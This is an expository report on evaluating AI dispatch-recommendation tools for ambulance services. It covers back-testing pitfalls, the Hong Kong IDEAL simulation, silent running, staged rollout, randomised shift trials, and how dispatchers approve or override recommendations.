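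Rare departures from the rule help little. If the dispatchers sent B once in 100 incidents, that single drive counts 100 times, so a flat tyre on it could decide the result. *Variance-Optimal Augmentation Logging for Counterfactual Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2022) states that when the new rule differs greatly from the one that produced the log, the estimate varies widely or may even be biased. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) adds that some past rules require vastly more data than others for the same precision. Both papers are about recommender systems, which usually have far more data than an ambulance service.

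Dispatchers also don't depart from a rule at random. One may have sent B because A's crew had just radioed that they needed ten minutes, or because she knew the road past the stadium was about to fill with people. B's recorded drives then come from times when B was an unusually good choice, and giving them more weight makes B look better than it is. The testers can estimate *p* from the records, but Bastani and colleagues note that this assumes no hidden factor affected both the choice and the result. An unlogged radio call like the one from A's crew would violate that assumption.

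Testers can also combine weighting with a travel-time model. They predict a time for every incident, then correct the average using the weighted prediction errors from incidents where the tool and the dispatchers agree. If the testers know the probabilities of the dispatchers' choices, the result is right on average even when the model is poor. But if the dispatchers followed a fixed rule, there are no errors to use for the correction wherever the tool and the dispatchers differ.

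*Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (Narita, Okumura and colleagues, 2022) develops a method that also accepts logs from fixed rules, and applies it to coupons on a large online platform. For ambulances, one source of information in such logs might be the boundary between two stations' areas, where a fixed plan sends different ambulances to houses on opposite sides of a street. Comparing those incidents would show something about addresses near the boundary, where a tool is also most likely to disagree with the plan, but little about the rest of the city.

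A service could also create some randomness itself. When two suitable ambulances have estimated arrival times within a few seconds of each other, CAD could list them in random order and record that it did so. After a year, the log would allow a fair comparison for near ties, but not for the larger disagreements that matter most.

### Why estimated gains come out too large

Since weighting rarely works for dispatch records, testers usually fill in the missing response times with predictions, often from the same model that the tool uses to rank the units. Suppose ambulance A really takes 8 minutes and B takes 9, and the dispatchers always send A. The tool's estimates are right on average, but each one is either 2 minutes too low or 2 minutes too high, with equal chances and independently of the other. That gives four equally likely cases:

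| Estimate for A (minutes) | Estimate for B (minutes) | Tool picks | Estimated time of that unit | True time of that unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7 | A | 6 | 8 |
| 6 | 11 | A | 6 | 8 |
| 10 | 7 | B | 7 | 9 |
| 10 | 11 | A | 10 | 8 |
| Average | | | 7.25 | 8.25 |

The tool makes the average response 15 seconds slower, but a back-test that compares its estimates with the dispatchers' recorded average of 8 minutes shows a saving of 45 seconds.

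More careful testers would use the recorded time when the tool agreed with the dispatchers and the tool's estimate only when it didn't. The four cases then give 8, 8, 7 and 8 minutes, an average of 7.75, so the back-test still reports a 15-second saving when the true result is a 15-second loss. The tool disagrees with the dispatchers only when it overestimates A and underestimates B, so its estimates are least accurate in the incidents where the testers have no recorded time for the tool's choice.

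*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) relates this to the "optimizer's curse", which Smith and Winkler described in 2006, and derives it from Jensen's inequality. For travel times, the inequality means that the smallest estimate is, on average, no larger than the smallest true average time, even if every estimate is unbiased. Adding candidate ambulances usually makes the problem worse, because at least one is more likely to have a badly underestimated time.

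A second model, trained on separate records, can be used to check the tool's choices, but it will miss mistakes that both models make. In the example, the second model's errors are unrelated to the first's, so its estimates for B average 9 minutes and reveal the loss. If neither set of records shows that a level crossing closes for long periods in the afternoon, however, both models will underestimate the time of every drive across it, and the tool will keep recommending those drives.

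Bastani and colleagues show that high accuracy doesn't prevent this either. In one of their examples, an outcome rises steadily with the size of a treatment, then drops to zero just before the maximum size. If the drop occupies the last 1% of the range, a straight line fitted to unlimited, randomised data has a typical error of only about 6% of the best possible outcome. But the line is highest at the maximum size, so an optimiser chooses that size. The line predicts 99.5% of the best possible outcome there, and the actual outcome is zero. The same problem arises in dispatch with drives that experienced dispatchers avoid. These drives are so rare in the records that errors in predicting their times barely change the model's average accuracy, but a tool that searches for the shortest time will find them.

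Several countries have used software to assign refugees to cities where they are likely to find work, and studies had estimated gains in employment of 22% to 75%. Bastani and colleagues simulated a similar population in which no assignment could do better than chance, and the usual evaluation still showed gains of about 60%. In a sample of 55 papers on data-driven decisions from the journal *Management Science*, they found that 53 relied on this kind of evaluation, and 35 of those used exactly the same model to choose the decisions and to judge them. After they shared their critique, one of the refugee research teams produced new estimates that don't depend on such a model, and these did establish gains. A tool with an inflated estimate may therefore still be useful, but the estimate can't establish that.

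The same bias arises when a supplier tries 20 versions of a tool on last year's incidents and reports the best result. *Valuing Winners* (2026) explains that when a decision-maker picks the option with the highest estimated outcome, that estimate is on average too high. A service can guard against this by setting aside some months of records that nobody uses until the supplier has settled on one version.

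### Replaying single incidents and simulating whole days

A replay treats each incident separately. Before every decision, the testers put the units back where the log shows they were, whatever the tool recommended earlier. This stays close to the records but ignores the consequences of the tool's own choices. If the tool recommends ambulance B for a call at 14:32 and the log shows B answering another call at 14:50, the replay counts B as answering both calls. It also misses delays that the tool's choices could cause later. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues note that in Nashville's data, sending responders away from their stations can lengthen the response to later incidents nearby.

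A full simulation starts with the units' positions in the morning and feeds in the day's calls in order. If the tool sends unit B to a call, B is unavailable until its simulated job ends, so the 14:50 call has to go to another unit. Only a full simulation can test whether a tool protects cover for later callers. However, once the tool chooses a different unit from the one actually sent, the simulated day starts to diverge from the recorded one, and soon nearly every response time is an estimate.

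The results then depend heavily on the simulator's assumptions. In the San Francisco simulation by Rautenstrauß and Schiffer, each call has a fixed service time, whichever ambulance attends. When no ambulance is free, calls queue in the order they arrived. The Nashville model also queues calls without priorities. A real dispatcher would send the next free ambulance to a cardiac arrest before a sprained ankle. Good choices matter most when the service has run out of ambulances, but that is also when simulations like these are least realistic.

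Rautenstrauß and Schiffer also calculate what a dispatcher who knew all of the day's calls in advance could have achieved. No tool can beat that figure in the same simulation, so the gap between it and the existing rule's result is the most a tool could save. If the gap is ten seconds, a claimed saving of a minute must be an error.

To validate a simulator, testers should first run it with dispatchers' actual choices, on months of records that they didn't use to build it. The simulated response times should match the recorded ones in each district and at each hour, for the slowest calls as well as on average. They should also compare how busy each ambulance was and how often none was free, because errors can cancel out. A simulator that makes drives too short and hospital stays too long may still produce the right average response time.

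A harder test uses a real change, such as the opening of a new station. The testers build the simulator from records before the opening and check whether it predicts the response times afterwards. This is closer to the simulator's intended use, since introducing the tool is also a change. If the simulator misjudges the effect of a new station by 40 seconds, its estimate that the tool saves 15 seconds is poor evidence of a real saving.

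### The Hong Kong study of sending two ambulances

In May 2026, Lin and colleagues published a back-test of IDEAL, a tool they developed with Hong Kong's Fire Services Department. For a cardiac arrest, some services send two ambulances in case one gets stuck, but the second is then unavailable to anyone else. IDEAL advises when a second one is worth sending. It starts with the ambulance and route that Google predicts to be fastest, then considers a range of plausible traffic conditions. The range is wider where past predictions were too short. In these conditions, roads with similar characteristics slow down together, so a second ambulance gains little from a route that is likely to jam at the same time as the first. If another route could be faster than the first by more than a preset threshold, the tool recommends a second ambulance.

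The department supplied 72,157 records of cardiac arrests from 2014 to 2023. Lin and colleagues used those from the north-west of Hong Kong Island, where ambulances from two depots, Morrison Hill and Mount Davis, often compete for the same calls. They dropped three months of the pandemic, addresses above the 60th floor, very short and very long trips, and cases in which more than 30 minutes passed between the call and the start of resuscitation. That left 1,781 records for training, about 2.5% of the total. None of these records included a measured drive time, so the researchers estimated it by taking the time from the call to the start of resuscitation and subtracting an estimated preparation time for the depot and 1.9 seconds for each floor of the building.

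The test simulated 1,160 incidents in current traffic at the locations of past cardiac arrests. The simulator gets a route from Google, moves the ambulance along one stretch of road in the time Google predicts for it, then gets a new route from that position. For each incident, it ran Google's route from each of the two depots and IDEAL's alternative route. The "delay" in this table is how much later the first ambulance arrived than the fastest of those three.

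| Strategy | Extra ambulances | Mean delay (seconds) | Mean delay in the worst 5% of incidents (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed region for each depot | none | 59.6 | 324.1 |
| Depot with the shorter Google time | none | 5.2 | 79.8 |
| Second ambulance when Google's range of times suggests it | 50% | 3.5 | 62.8 |
| One ambulance from each depot, always | 100% | 3.4 | 60.9 |
| IDEAL, second ambulance when the gap is large | 50% | 2.5 | 43.3 |
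| IDEAL, always two | 100% | 1.0 | 20.5 |

Most of the improvement comes from replacing fixed regions with Google's travel-time predictions, which saves 54 seconds on average and needs neither IDEAL nor extra ambulances. Always sending two ambulances with IDEAL saves another 4 seconds. Lin and colleagues report that Hong Kong already dispatches by predicted travel time, so the 4 seconds are a fairer measure of what the tool would add there. By the survival figures they cite, saving 4 seconds would raise survival by at most about half a percentage point, or one life for roughly every 200 extra ambulances sent. The gain is concentrated in a few bad cases, with the average delay in the worst 5% falling by about a minute.

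The paper also reports that IDEAL's advantage over Google's single choice is highly significant (*p* = 1.7 × 10⁻²⁸). This was bound to happen because always sending two ambulances means sending the same first ambulance plus another, so help can't arrive later in the simulator. The second ambulance made no difference in 999 of the 1,160 incidents.

The comparison with sending one ambulance from each depot is more informative, because both strategies use two ambulances. Sending one from each depot included the fastest option in 88.4% of incidents, and IDEAL did in 95.8%. In the 11.6% of incidents where the depot strategy missed the fastest option, IDEAL's route must have been faster than Google's routes from both depots. Since there are only two depots, the fastest ambulance left from the same depot as one of the others but took a different road. IDEAL's advantage over this strategy therefore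 comes from its choice of route and depends on the crew following it.

The researchers repeated the test in another district, Sha Tin, with two other depots and no retraining. Over 705 incidents, IDEAL with two ambulances included the fastest option 98.2% of the time, against 73.9% for one from each depot. It is encouraging that the tool worked in a district it wasn't trained on. But the figures also mean that IDEAL's route beat both of Google's in about a quarter of incidents, in a simulator that treats Google's predictions as the truth. Some of this advantage may come from how the simulator joins successive predictions.

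Every arrival time in the study is simulated. Ambulances with sirens would probably travel faster than Google estimates, as they did in Denmark and Sweden, so the tool would save fewer seconds. The traffic data is real and dates from after the training records, so the model can't have learned from it, but it doesn't show traffic at the time of the original incidents.

The study also replays incidents one at a time. In the replay, both depots always have an ambulance ready, and sending two never makes the next caller wait. Lin and colleagues leave that possible delay to be accounted for in the threshold, which each service would have to set for itself. Hong Kong would need a full simulation that includes all its other emergencies to find out whether IDEAL is worth using.

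### What to measure

The average response time can improve while some callers wait much longer. If a tool saves 10 seconds on 99 calls and adds 10 minutes to the hundredth, the average still falls by almost 4 seconds. Testers should therefore also report the slowest 5% and 1% of responses, and individually review the incidents where the tool's choice appears to add the most delay.

They should also break the results down by district, hour and type of incident. The Singapore model's results show why. On the test calls, the share of patients ranked as more urgent than paramedics later judged them to be fell from 45.7% to 31.1% with the model. The share ranked as less urgent rose from 6.7% to 8.1%, though Wang and colleagues describe it as staying at a similar level. Across all 361,506 cases, that rise would mean about 5,000 more patients ranked too low. The change also varied by complaint,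 with patients ranked too low more often under some of the call-taker's question sets and less often under others.

When test results are split into small groups, some groups will look bad by chance. With 20 districts, four periods of the day and five incident types, there are 400 groups, so 20,000 incidents give an average of only 50 per group. The testers can check the worst groups against another year's records before deciding that the tool has a problem there.

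Comparing arrival times doesn't always show whether the tool or the dispatcher chose better, because sending a crew that arrives later may be right if the nearer crew lacked the necessary equipment. Experienced dispatchers should therefore review a sample of the disagreements, and every one in which the tool's choice might have been dangerous. They should see both choices and the information available at the time, without being told which choice was the tool's. They also shouldn't know how the patient fared, since knowing that a patient died can make a reasonable decision look wrong. Including some incidents in which the tool and the dispatcher agreed also helps, because both can make the same mistake.

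### How many incidents are enough

If the reviewers find no dangerous recommendations in *n* independent incidents, the service can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no dangerous recommendations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

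To show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 recommendations are dangerous, a service therefore needs to test the tool on about 30,000 incidents without finding a dangerous recommendation. A control room that handles 500 incidents a day collects that many in two months, while one that handles 20 a day needs four years. If the reviewers find a single dangerous recommendation, the service needs about 47,000 incidents. Even if experts had approved every recommendation in the Hong Kong test, its 1,160 incidents could only have shown a rate below about 1 in 390. At 500 incidents a day, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would still mean one dangerous recommendation every 20 days.

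The rule also assumes that the reviewers recognise every dangerous recommendation. If they miss half of them, 30,000 apparently safe incidents support a limit of only 1 in 5,000. The rule further assumes that incidents are independent. If a flood closes the same bridge for 400 calls in one night, those calls are closer to one test than to 400. A year of records without a flood contains no evidence about how the tool performs during one. The service also has to test separately, with deliberately damaged data, how the tool behaves when a feed fails, because a log from a period when every feed worked contains no such cases.

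### How dispatchers will react

A back-test compares the tool's choices with decisions that people made without it. In live use, a dispatcher sees the recommendation before deciding, and the result could be better or worse than either would achieve alone. She may catch the tool's errors and accept its good recommendations. She may also approve an ambulance she would not have picked herself, or spend 15 seconds working out why the tool recommended it while the caller waits.

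Good results on old records therefore don't guarantee any improvement in the control room. Wang and colleagues mention a randomised trial in Copenhagen in which software that recognises cardiac arrest during emergency calls didn't significantly improve dispatchers' recognition of it. That trial didn't involve choosing which unit to send, but the same limit applies because old records can't show how dispatchers respond to advice they never received.

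## Silent running and staged live use

A good back-test does not show which of the control room's decisions the tool should advise on. A study of a Welsh control room suggests that the decision to send a unit may be the wrong one to start with.

### Where to place the tool

Wilson, Roach and colleagues (2026), in *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch*, studied the hub in Cwmbran that sends specialist critical care teams, by helicopter or fast car, to patients anywhere in Wales. A clinician and an experienced allocator run it together in 12-hour shifts. The Welsh ambulance service receives nearly 2,000 emergency calls a day, and its ordinary dispatchers handle all of them. The hub's staff search the same calls for the few patients who need intensive care at the scene, and send a team to about 15 incidents a day.

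A researcher spent more than 50 hours immersed in the hub's work and about 50 more in meetings and discussions with staff, then recorded their interactions for 22 hours across five shifts. They spoke to each other or to someone outside about once every two minutes. Between these interruptions they made three kinds of decision:

1. **View.** Each call is one line on a list, with a place, an age, a code and a few typed words. A busy list holds 250 calls, of which fewer than 50 fit on the screen. Staff decide which lines to open, and they open more than half.
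2. **Interrogate.** After reading the call-taker's notes, they decide whether to find out more by listening to the live call or contacting someone at the scene. Fewer than 2% of calls get this much attention.
3. **Dispatch.** The clinician decides whether to send a team.

Wilson and colleagues conclude that a tool should help staff decide which calls to view, by showing a simple score beside each call. The information on each line is already in one system and one format. Staff could also check a few of the tool's doubtful scores every shift, whereas doing the same for decisions to dispatch would take far too long. If a score is too high, staff look at a call they didn't need to see.

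A score that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, because staff may never open the call. The service once had a simple aid of this kind, which let call-takers flag calls that might interest the hub. They flagged many irrelevant calls and missed many relevant ones, and the service eventually removed the feature.

The staff were reluctant to accept a ready-made list of suggested dispatches. They thought a clinician's approval would mean little unless she had reviewed the same information as the tool. Much of the information the staff use isn't in any database, such as which crew has faulty equipment today, which hospital is short of space and when a busy team will probably be free. They also ask questions based on what they hear, such as whether the baby crying in the background is the one who was choking.

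A tool also can't easily learn the right answer from past outcomes. If a patient dies before the team can treat them, the record shows no critical care intervention, just as it does for a patient who never needed the team. Patients who needed a team but never got one are hard to find in the records.

The study covered one unusual hub, whose staff were judging a tool they had only imagined. They decide whether a patient needs a scarce team, while an ordinary dispatcher mostly decides which of several ambulances to send, and AVL and crew status supply more of the data for that decision. The study therefore doesn't rule out unit recommendations. But a service that wants them should first write down what its dispatchers know that isn't recorded in CAD. It might also begin by adding the tool's travel times to the existing list of units, so that dispatchers can compare them with their own experience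 before the service lets the tool reorder the list.

### Running the tool unseen

In silent running, the tool receives the live feeds and makes a recommendation for every incident, but dispatchers never see it. The method is common in medicine, and a dispatch service has to adapt what hospitals have learned. *STEP* (Campanella, Croken and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 75 such trials in 16 countries. Practice varies widely. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), no formal guidelines exist, and some trials reported measures that had no clinical use. An international project called CANAIRI is now developing guidance.

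Campanella and colleagues built software that runs silent trials of AI in pathology laboratories. It stores the model's version with each result and keeps a record of what it found, submitted, completed and failed to complete. For the call about the father with chest pain, the equivalent log would contain:

- the time at which the incident reached the tool, and the time at which the recommendation was ready
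- every input the tool used, with its age, such as a vehicle position from 40 seconds earlier
- the full ranking, with the estimated travel times and the versions of the model and the map
- the unit the dispatcher sent, when she sent it and when it arrived
- any error, including the absence of a recommendation

Errors matter because a back-test tends to hide them. If the tool crashes on an old incident, the tester restarts it and gets an answer. On a live incident, the same crash would leave the dispatcher without a recommendation. Suppose that, for 1,000 live incidents, the tool produces 900 recommendations in time and 880 of them are sound. The supplier can truthfully report that 98% were sound, but dispatchers would have had sound advice for only 88% of incidents.

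Silent running also measures delay. A recommendation that takes 25 seconds usually comes too late if dispatchers tend to choose within 20. Testers should report delay separately for the busiest hours, because an acceptable average can hide slowdowns at times like New Year's Eve, when dozens of incidents are open at once. They should do the same for downtime. A tool that works 99.5% of the time is still unavailable for more than three and a half hours a month, and it matters whether those hours fall on quiet nights or during storms.

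Live data can also differ from the records that testers used. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, reviewed 18 studies of medical AI after its development and found that strong results on past data often didn't persist in later tests. One model's performance dropped sharply in its first silent trial. A sound model can also fail because of the conditions where it is used. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, describe an eye-screening system that matched specialists on past images but failed in clinics in Thailand, where poor lighting and slow internet led it to reject images or time out. Control rooms face similar problems when vehicles lose signal in a valley or crews press their status buttons late.

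### How long to stay silent

*The silent trial* advises hospitals to choose a setting with enough patients to finish within a reasonable time. No published guidance sets a length for silent trials in dispatch. As in a back-test, the number of disagreements matters more than the number of days. If a control room handles 100 incidents a day and the tool's recommendations differ from the dispatchers' decisions on 15% of them, the trial will collect 500 disagreements in about five weeks. If one incident in 100 is a cardiac arrest, collecting 500 disagreements about cardiac arrests at the same rate would take about nine years.

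The period also has to include the conditions that cause trouble. Eight weeks (an illustrative figure) might be a sensible minimum for a first silent run, but the service should extend it if those weeks included no public holiday, bad weather or CAD update. The tool must stay unchanged throughout. If the supplier repairs a fault in week six, the service should restart the run, because the earlier results came from a different version of the tool.

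Even a long silent run gives no response time for a unit that the tool recommended but the dispatcher did not send. Unlike with old records, though, testers can ask the dispatcher about a disagreement on the same shift, while she still remembers, for example, that the nearer crew had asked for ten minutes. A busy dispatch room may only have time for a few such questions per shift.

Silent running can't replace a trial in which dispatchers see the advice. *TRIAGE*, a framework for assessing medical AI, describes such a trial as necessary for measuring how a tool changes people's decisions. A silent tool may also detect something the dispatcher has missed, such as a free ambulance two streets from a cardiac arrest. The service should decide beforehand how to handle such cases. If testers read the log only the next day, they can't help that patient, but they can report a repeated failure in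 the control room's current practice.

### From silent running to wider use

Guidance on clinical AI broadly agrees on the order of the stages. Fosset and colleagues propose testing on past data, a check that the tool fits the work, a pilot at one site, a randomised trial at several sites, and monitoring throughout the tool's use. For the early live stage, they point to DECIDE-AI, a 2022 reporting guideline under which researchers document how staff interact with the tool and what changes during the pilot. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) adds that a successful silent run doesn't by itself justify live use, and that every move to a new stage needs criteria set in advance, named owners and a way to reverse it. Ramos also argues for phased adoption in police dispatch, but offers no trial data.

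The sources disagree about whether a randomised trial is always necessary. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* includes one in its six stages, while Fosset and colleagues would let a low-risk model skip the trials if other sites have validated it and its performance is stable. A tool that recommends ambulances hardly qualifies for that exemption, since a bad recommendation can delay help and a model that works in one city may not suit the roads of another.

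The table adapts these stages to dispatch. Every number in it is illustrative, and a service would have to set its own.

| Stage | Entry condition | What to watch | Who may stop it | When to go back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back-test | The service has rebuilt the data available at each decision and fixed the tool's version | Dangerous recommendations; the slowest 5% of estimated responses | The service's head of testing | After a dangerous recommendation, the supplier repairs the tool and the service tests it on unused records |
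| Silent running | The tool makes no dangerous recommendation on the unused records | Share of incidents with a recommendation within 5 seconds; age of the data; downtime | The control room's technical lead | To the back-test, if fewer than 99% arrive in time in any week or one is dangerous |
| Advice to six trained dispatchers for low-priority incidents | Eight silent weeks without a return; the six have practised working without the tool | Time taken to decide; overrides and their reasons; response times for all incidents | Each dispatcher at her own desk; the duty supervisor for everyone | To silent running, if the advice contributes to a serious delay or decisions take 10 seconds longer |
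| Randomised comparison | Three months of advice without a return; a written analysis plan | Average and slowest responses, by priority and district; harm to patients | The duty supervisor; an independent safety monitor | To the six dispatchers, if the slowest 5% of responses lengthen by a minute |
| Wider use | The trial shows a benefit, with no group harmed beyond a limit set in advance | The same measures every month | The duty supervisor; the head of operations | To whichever stage tests the suspected fault, if results worsen or the tool changes |

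A supervisor on shift should be able to switch the tool off without asking the oversight team or the supplier, and without first proving that the tool was at fault. Fosset and colleagues recommend an oversight team with a clinician, a data scientist, a statistician, a regulatory specialist and a patient or community representative, which in their example meets weekly. Such a team is well placed to decide whether the tool should return, but it can't help a supervisor who sees bad recommendations during a night shift.

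London's ambulance service introduced its 1992 system in one phase, so it couldn't find the faults with a small group of dispatchers first. If only six dispatchers start with the tool, the rest of the room works as before and can take over their incidents. The six shouldn't all be enthusiasts, or the service will learn little about how their colleagues would use the tool.

### Starting with low-priority incidents

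If the tool recommends a poor unit, a patient with a sprained ankle will probably wait longer in discomfort, but a patient in cardiac arrest could die. When the incident isn't urgent, the dispatcher also has more time to examine the recommendation and can reverse a bad decision before it does much harm. A Swedish trial of software that ranks patients took the same precaution by including only low-priority patients.

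However, low-priority incidents can still be risky. In Wales, a call can begin in one of the lowest categories and move up when its details change. The tool should therefore withdraw its recommendation as soon as an incident's priority rises, and leave the dispatcher with the normal list. The choice of unit also affects other people, because an ambulance on its way to a sprained ankle can't go to the next cardiac arrest. A pilot that measures only low-priority response times could miss the worst harm it causes, so the service has to monitor the response to every incident in the area.

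Success with ankle injuries wouldn't show that the tool is safe for cardiac arrests. Crews drive to cardiac arrests with sirens on, and the Danish journeys suggest that a travel-time correction that works for low-priority drives could make estimates for siren drives worse. A cardiac arrest may also need two crews instead of one. The dispatcher has seconds to decide and may approve advice she would question on a calmer call. Even thousands of harmless low-priority recommendations can't put an upper limit on how often the tool would fail on a kind of incident it has never handled.

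Major incidents, such as train crashes, are harder still. They need many units at once, police may close surrounding roads, and commanders at the scene may hold vehicles back. The tool will have learned from very few such incidents, perhaps none. A service can test the tool in exercises, but until it has better evidence, it should switch the tool off and use the response plan when someone declares a major incident.

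Each new type of incident should therefore have its own silent run and period of limited advice. Evidence about the tool's choices applies only to the kinds of incident it has handled. The service doesn't need to gather new evidence that the tool stays available under load, because that evidence applies to all incidents.

### Comparing shifts at random

A trial can randomise whole shifts, so that the participating dispatchers all have the tool or all work without it. This avoids most of the problem with randomising individual incidents, which is that they share units. If the tool sends ambulance B to one caller, B is unavailable for the next, who may be in the group without the tool. Any harm or benefit then spreads to both groups and is hidden when they are compared. Jobs that begin before a change of shift still affect the next shift, so the analysis might leave out the first hour of each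 one.

Thousands of incidents then count as only a few hundred shifts. Suppose that the average response time varies between shifts with a standard deviation of 40 seconds, and that the tool really saves 15 seconds. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the trial needs:

shifts in each group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 40² / 15² ≈ 112

With two shifts a day, that takes less than four months. A saving of 4 seconds, the most that the tool in the Hong Kong simulation saved beyond what Google's estimates did, would take more than four years to detect, so a service that expects such a small gain has little reason to start.

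Fosset and colleagues object that conventional randomised trials often last so long that the model is out of date by the end. This is less of a problem in dispatch, where the response time is known within the hour, than for a treatment whose effect takes a year to appear. The objection does apply to measuring survival, which usually requires a far larger trial than measuring response times. A faster average response is only indirect evidence that more patients live.

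### Testing again after a change

Fosset and colleagues illustrate updates with a hypothetical model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Three months after its introduction, its predictions get worse for patients aged 70 and over. The hospital switches off the alerts for those patients only, finds that a change in working practices has altered the timing of the data, and adjusts the model. The new version must pass fairness checks and a seven-day silent test before it replaces the old one. The hospital archives both versions.

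A dispatch tool's version includes more than its model. A new road map, response plan or set of crew status codes can change its recommendations without anyone touching the model. The service should give each combination a number, record it with every recommendation, and repeat the earlier stages in proportion to the change. These durations are again illustrative:

- A temporary road closure is ordinary data and needs no new test if the tool has already shown that it handles closures.
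- A new edition of the map calls for another back-test and a week of silent running, with attention to the roads that changed.
- A retrained model needs a back-test on recent records that it didn't learn from, four silent weeks, and a return to the six dispatchers.
- A new aim, such as protecting cover instead of sending the nearest unit, makes it a new tool, which starts again from the beginning.

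A week of silent running can reveal crashes, delays and sudden changes in the rankings, but it's too short to establish safety, since a control room with 20 incidents a day would handle only 140. The service can get more from the week by running the new version silently while the old one continues to advise, and reviewing every incident where their recommendations differ. It should also practise switching back to the old version, because the old model may not work with the new map.

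Once a tool is in use, it also affects the records used to test the next version. Dispatchers who follow its advice will appear to agree with any later version that makes similar choices, including similar mistakes. Fosset and colleagues describe the same problem in hospitals, where a model's warnings change the treatment, and therefore the outcomes, from which the next model learns. This makes the shifts without the tool in the randomised trial valuable. A service could keep a few such shifts each month after the trial ends, so it always has recent decisions that the tool didn't influence.

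### The cost of going slowly

If the tool works, patients go without its benefit during every month of testing. Suppose a service attends 500 cardiac arrests a year and the tool would save 15 seconds on each. In the survival model used for the earlier ambulance example, each minute of delay lowers the chance of survival by nearly seven percentage points, so a year spent on the earlier stages would mean about eight deaths that the tool could have prevented.

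By the same calculation, if the tool adds 15 seconds, immediate use everywhere causes about eight extra deaths a year, and without a comparison group the service may not notice. Until the result is clear or someone stops it, a randomised trial on half of all shifts saves about four fewer lives a year than immediate use if the tool helps, and causes about four extra deaths a year if it harms. Good results on past data often fail to persist, so a service can't assume that the tool will help.

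Randomising the order in which control rooms start using the tool may not delay its introduction. A service with eight control rooms probably can't train all their staff in the same month, so some rooms have to wait anyway. In a stepped-wedge trial, the service draws lots for the order, and the rooms still waiting provide a comparison for those that have started. The weakness of this design is that more rooms use the tool in later months, so the analysis has to separate the tool's effect from the weather, the season and anything else that changed over time.

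The objection is strongest against silent running, which helps no callers while it lasts. A service can shorten the wait by training its dispatchers during the silent weeks. The service also needn't delay simpler improvements. A control room that still dispatches by fixed regions could switch to predicted travel times after a much shorter test, since that change brought most of the gain in the Hong Kong simulation. It could then use the result as the standard the new tool has to beat.

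## Dispatcher approval and override, and what trials have found

In live use, the tool's effect depends on what the dispatcher does with each recommendation, and the screen design can make checking recommendations easy or discourage it. Two randomised trials have measured how control-room staff respond to advice from a machine-learning tool. Both tools gave advice about patients, and neither recommended which unit to send.

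### What the dispatcher sees

For the call about the father with chest pain, the dispatcher's screen might show the following list. All the values are invented.

| Unit | Estimated arrival | Position last reported | Reason for its rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance B | 7 minutes (6 to 9) | 8 seconds ago | Three other free units stay in its district |
| Ambulance A | 6 minutes (5 to 8) | 12 seconds ago | Nearest, but the only free unit in the north |
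| Ambulance C | 9 minutes (7 to 13) | 4 minutes ago | Leaving hospital |

The dispatcher can see from the arrival times that B would probably reach the father a minute later than A, but the ranges overlap, so B could arrive first. She can also see how old C's position is, and that C may be somewhere else by now. The display also gives the reason B is ranked first. If she has just heard that another crew in the north is about to come free, that reason no longer holds, and she can send A.

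A numerical score, such as 0.83, would give the dispatcher nothing to check, and a long explanation wouldn't help because she has only seconds to read it.

### Sending the unit

The dispatcher selects a row and presses a key to send that unit. Every row should require the same two actions, with none selected in advance. If the screen opens with the recommended unit, B, already selected, the dispatcher can accept it with one press, while any other choice takes longer.

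Suppose accepting a recommendation takes one second, but overriding it takes 13 because the software opens a warning box and requires a typed reason. In the survival model used earlier, a 12-second delay in a cardiac arrest lowers the chance of survival by about 1.4 percentage points. A dispatcher who thinks A is slightly better than the recommended B might then be right to accept B, only because the software makes overriding slow.

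The ranking also shouldn't change while the dispatcher is selecting a unit. Positions update every few seconds, so the list can reorder just as she reaches for a row, and she may send a unit she didn't choose. The software can freeze the ranking once she starts to select and show any changes beside the list. If a colleague has taken her chosen ambulance in the meantime, CAD should reject the dispatch order and show her the reason.

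Once a unit is moving, the software can ask why she overrode the recommendation. A short list of codes is enough:

- the crew reported something by radio
- the position or status on the screen was wrong
- the unit lacked the right skills or equipment
- the road or the entrance was a problem
- the patient's condition had changed
- the options were nearly equal
- another reason, or no time to give one

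Without the last code, a dispatcher with three calls waiting will press whichever code comes first. Accurate codes help the service find faults. If dispatchers give a wrong status as the reason for half of all overrides at one station, the problem is probably with the crews' buttons or the feed, and retraining the model won't fix it.

CAD already has a function that works this way. APCO International's *Unified CAD Functional Requirements*, a set of sample requirements that American agencies can copy into a tender, describes how CAD should flag a new incident that may duplicate an open one. The software compares locations and incident types, and the user decides whether the two incidents are the same. The requirements also include the ability to override an incident's priority.

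### Recording and reviewing decisions

APCO International wants CAD to record the time, operator, console and nature of the change for every transaction, and to keep the old entry when a new one replaces it. That records what the dispatcher did, but an investigator also needs to know what she saw. If the log holds only "ambulance A sent, 14:32:10", nobody can tell whether A was first or fifth on her list, or whether the list had appeared at all. The log that the service began during silent running should therefore also include the list as displayed, the time it appeared and the code she gave. Lee and colleagues likewise want the AI's output, any override and the final decision to be documented and open to audit.

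Dispatchers will worry about who reads these records. If managers rank staff by how often they follow the tool, the safest choice for a dispatcher's career is to accept every recommendation. She already has a reason to do so, because a bad outcome after an override looks like her own mistake, while after an acceptance she can say she followed the tool. A service can counter this with a written rule that it won't penalise an override that was reasonable given the information she had, whatever happened to the patient. The service can still act against a dispatcher who repeatedly overrides the tool to spare a friend's crew unpleasant jobs.

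Comparing individual dispatchers is also statistically weak where serious cases are rare. In Copenhagen, each of about 65 dispatchers handles only 10 to 20 cardiac arrests a year. *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021) reports that the researchers who tested a tool there chose not to compare dispatchers, partly to keep the dispatchers' cooperation.

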